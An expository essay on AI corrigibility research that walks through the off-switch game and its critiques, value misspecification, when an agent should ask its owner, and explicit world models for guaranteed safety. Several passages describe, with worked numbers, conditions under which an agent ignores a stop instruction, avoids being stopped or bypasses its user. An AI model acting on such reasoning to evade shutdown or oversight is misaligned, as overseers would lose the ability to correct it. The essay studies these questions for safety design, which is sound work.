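The theorem mostly does not apply to a decision tree with two fixed options, because an agent that follows the tree can do no worse than the worse option. It becomes relevant when an agent can invent options or keep adjusting settings, as agents built on language models often can.

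The philosopher Sven Neth has raised a different objection, that the theorem covers only objectives that omit an attribute altogether, whereas a simplified objective might still respond to everything a person values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They therefore looked for disastrous objectives that omit no attribute, and found a condition under which such objectives exist.

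They also studied worlds with a finite number of states. If people consider no state perfect, an objective that is wrong about a single state can lead to disaster. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the setting that makes two trains crash.

This proves that an almost correct objective can lead to disaster, but not that disaster is likely. An owner reading a table with four rows would notice a crash in the top row. With twenty switches, the table would have more than a million rows, too many for the owner to check.

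### The off-switch game

People can revise an agent's objective only if the agent lets them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent has a reason to do so. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot is uncertain about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

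If the person always judges correctly, the robot gains this much by waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The expected gain from letting the owner decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose an agent managing a server wants to restore an old backup, which it thinks will gain the owner $1,000 with probability 0.8 and lose $3,000 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $3,000 = $200 on average. If the agent waits, the owner allows only the good restorations, so waiting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 = $800 on average. Asking therefore gains the owner an average of $600, which is the value of perfect information about U, the action's value to the owner.

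People make mistakes, though. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth $800 − $1,400*e*, which is better than acting as long as *e* is below 0.43. But if the agent is 99% sure that the restoration is good, waiting is better only when *e* is below about 0.03. A confident agent therefore has a reason to ask only people who are almost always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes sensible. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler travelling alone switch it off.

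*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people reason imperfectly, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty about what they value. A decision tree that puts the cost of a breach at exactly $100,000 contains no such uncertainty. A designer who wants the agent to ask its owner therefore has to enter ranges for the costs and include asking as an option. If the ranges are wider than the evidence warrants, the agent makes worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of options.

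Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an agent may lose its incentive to obey when its model of people's values is wrong, which is when they most need an off switch. In one of his examples, a programming error reverses a sign in 10% of agents. In half of those cases, the agent ignores an instruction to stop and causes a loss of 50. The most anyone can gain in the game is 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does. When Carey hard-coded the agent to obey a stop instruction, the person could achieve an expected value of 0.9. The problem returned if the agent could avoid situations in which people can stop it.

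Carey would prefer safety to depend on one small, verified component rather than on a set of correct beliefs about values. An explicit decision model makes this easier, because designers can put the stop mechanism in a separate program that the solver can't affect.

Another objection, from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), is that the proof assumes the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to learn, and exact updating can be impossibly slow in large models. This objection is stronger against trained networks than against a solver with a small tree, which is built to satisfy both assumptions.

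Neth's point about misleading answers applies to both. In his example, an assistant thinks that the value of booking a hotel for its user lies anywhere between −10 and 90. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking. Neth concludes that designers can either prove that an agent will defer by making strong assumptions, which real agents may not satisfy, or make weak assumptions and prove very little.

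The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and only the assistant knows whether it is written for the old or the new version of the operating system. Only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely:

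| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks and the user can answer only yes or no, their best possible average is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. An agent can therefore have a reason to bypass its user even when it shares the user's goals perfectly.

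But if the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. This is a reason for the server agent to send the engineer the tree and the evidence along with the request for approval. However, Garber and colleagues also found cases in which limited communication makes the agent defer less.

They also treat the person's answer as free. In the backup example, asking is worth $600, so the agent shouldn't ask if waking the engineer costs $700.

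### Substitutes for unease

Phillips considers a model sufficient when the accountable person no longer feels uneasy. An agent working alone needs another way to tell when its model is insufficient for the case at hand.

An agent could ask a person whenever its options are nearly tied, which is easy to calculate. The off-switch game gives this rule some support, because for the bell-shaped beliefs that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot, the gain from waiting for the person's decision is largest when acting and stopping have the same expected value. But a tie alone isn't a reason to ask. If the probability of a fault is known to be 0.025, installing and postponing both have an expected cost of $1,000, and an engineer who can only choose between them can't reduce it.

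Suppose instead that the probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.04. The average is the same, but an engineer who knows which is right would install at 0.01, at a cost of $400, and postpone at 0.04, at a cost of $1,000. The expected cost falls to $700, so the engineer's knowledge is worth $300.

The value of information minus the cost of getting it is therefore a better trigger. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) calls this difference the net expected value of perfect information. In this example, the agent should consult an engineer whose time costs $150 but not one whose time costs $500.

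Both signs come from the model, so they fail when the model is confidently wrong. If the tree assigns zero probability to a breach, the options appear $2,000 apart and news about attackers appears worthless.

The owner could list the conditions for which they approved the model, which might include a familiar vendor, an engineer on duty and no open security alert. Checking this list doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. It would have caught the 3 a.m. update, which the agent installed because its tree assumed somebody could reverse a fault. But the list covers only conditions that somebody thought of. A second language model could read each case and name facts the tree leaves out. That comes closest to what the engineer did when he objected to the first tree, but it needs testing.

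The agent should combine these signs, because they detect different problems. It also has to limit how often it asks, because an engineer who receives several requests a day may start approving them unread, which raises the error rate *e* until asking is no longer worthwhile. The owner can measure this error rate by including a few proposals that the engineer should refuse.

### Explicit world models

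Some researchers want to use explicit models to prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of such proposals, each with three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states what must or must not happen, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. These proposals only have to rule out unsafe options, not rank the options as a decision model does.

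The world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where possible it should overestimate the danger. Suppose a specification forbids any action with an expected cost above $5,000. If the fault probability could be as high as 0.10 and an outage could cost up to $60,000, the verifier uses the worst case, an expected cost of $6,000, and blocks the installation, even though the best estimate is $2,000. The owner doesn't need exact numbers, but the agent may be unable to do anything useful until somebody narrows the ranges.

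*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that could assist researchers and act as a guardrail on AI agents. Such a guardrail would help when an agent writes its own decision model and skews the numbers towards what it already wants to do, but it wouldn't catch an error caused by a fact that both systems lacked.

The main objection is that the world is too open-ended for anyone to specify fully. A guarantee holds only within the world model, so it can be worthless if the model omits a possible event, such as the fire that damaged all five cooling systems at Browns Ferry. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, adds that accurate predictions don't establish safety. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or execution, and can persist when the system updates itself.

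*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers a reply, proposing that agents learn a predictive model as they interact with their surroundings and build a symbolic version that a program can check, so that they can detect and correct departures from the specification. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured how much the simplified model differed from the original. The approach could help with gradual changes, such as a vendor's updates becoming less reliable. It is less convincing for rare events, because an agent learns little about breaches from a year without one.

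Specifying an agent's values may be even harder than specifying its model of the world. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues against giving an advanced AI a single utility function, partly because some objectives can't be reduced to one another. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a researcher with a laboratory at Berkeley says the field used to "pretend" that designers could write down a perfect reward function, but now learns one from human feedback. But the owner of a trained network can't open it and correct the cost of a breach, as they could with a decision tree.

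The objection that the world is too open is strong against a guarantee for a general assistant, because nobody can list all its possible effects. The objection is weaker for the payment server, where an engineer can list most of the ways an update could go wrong. Even if that list is incomplete, a program can enforce a simple limit, such as never updating more than one server at a time.
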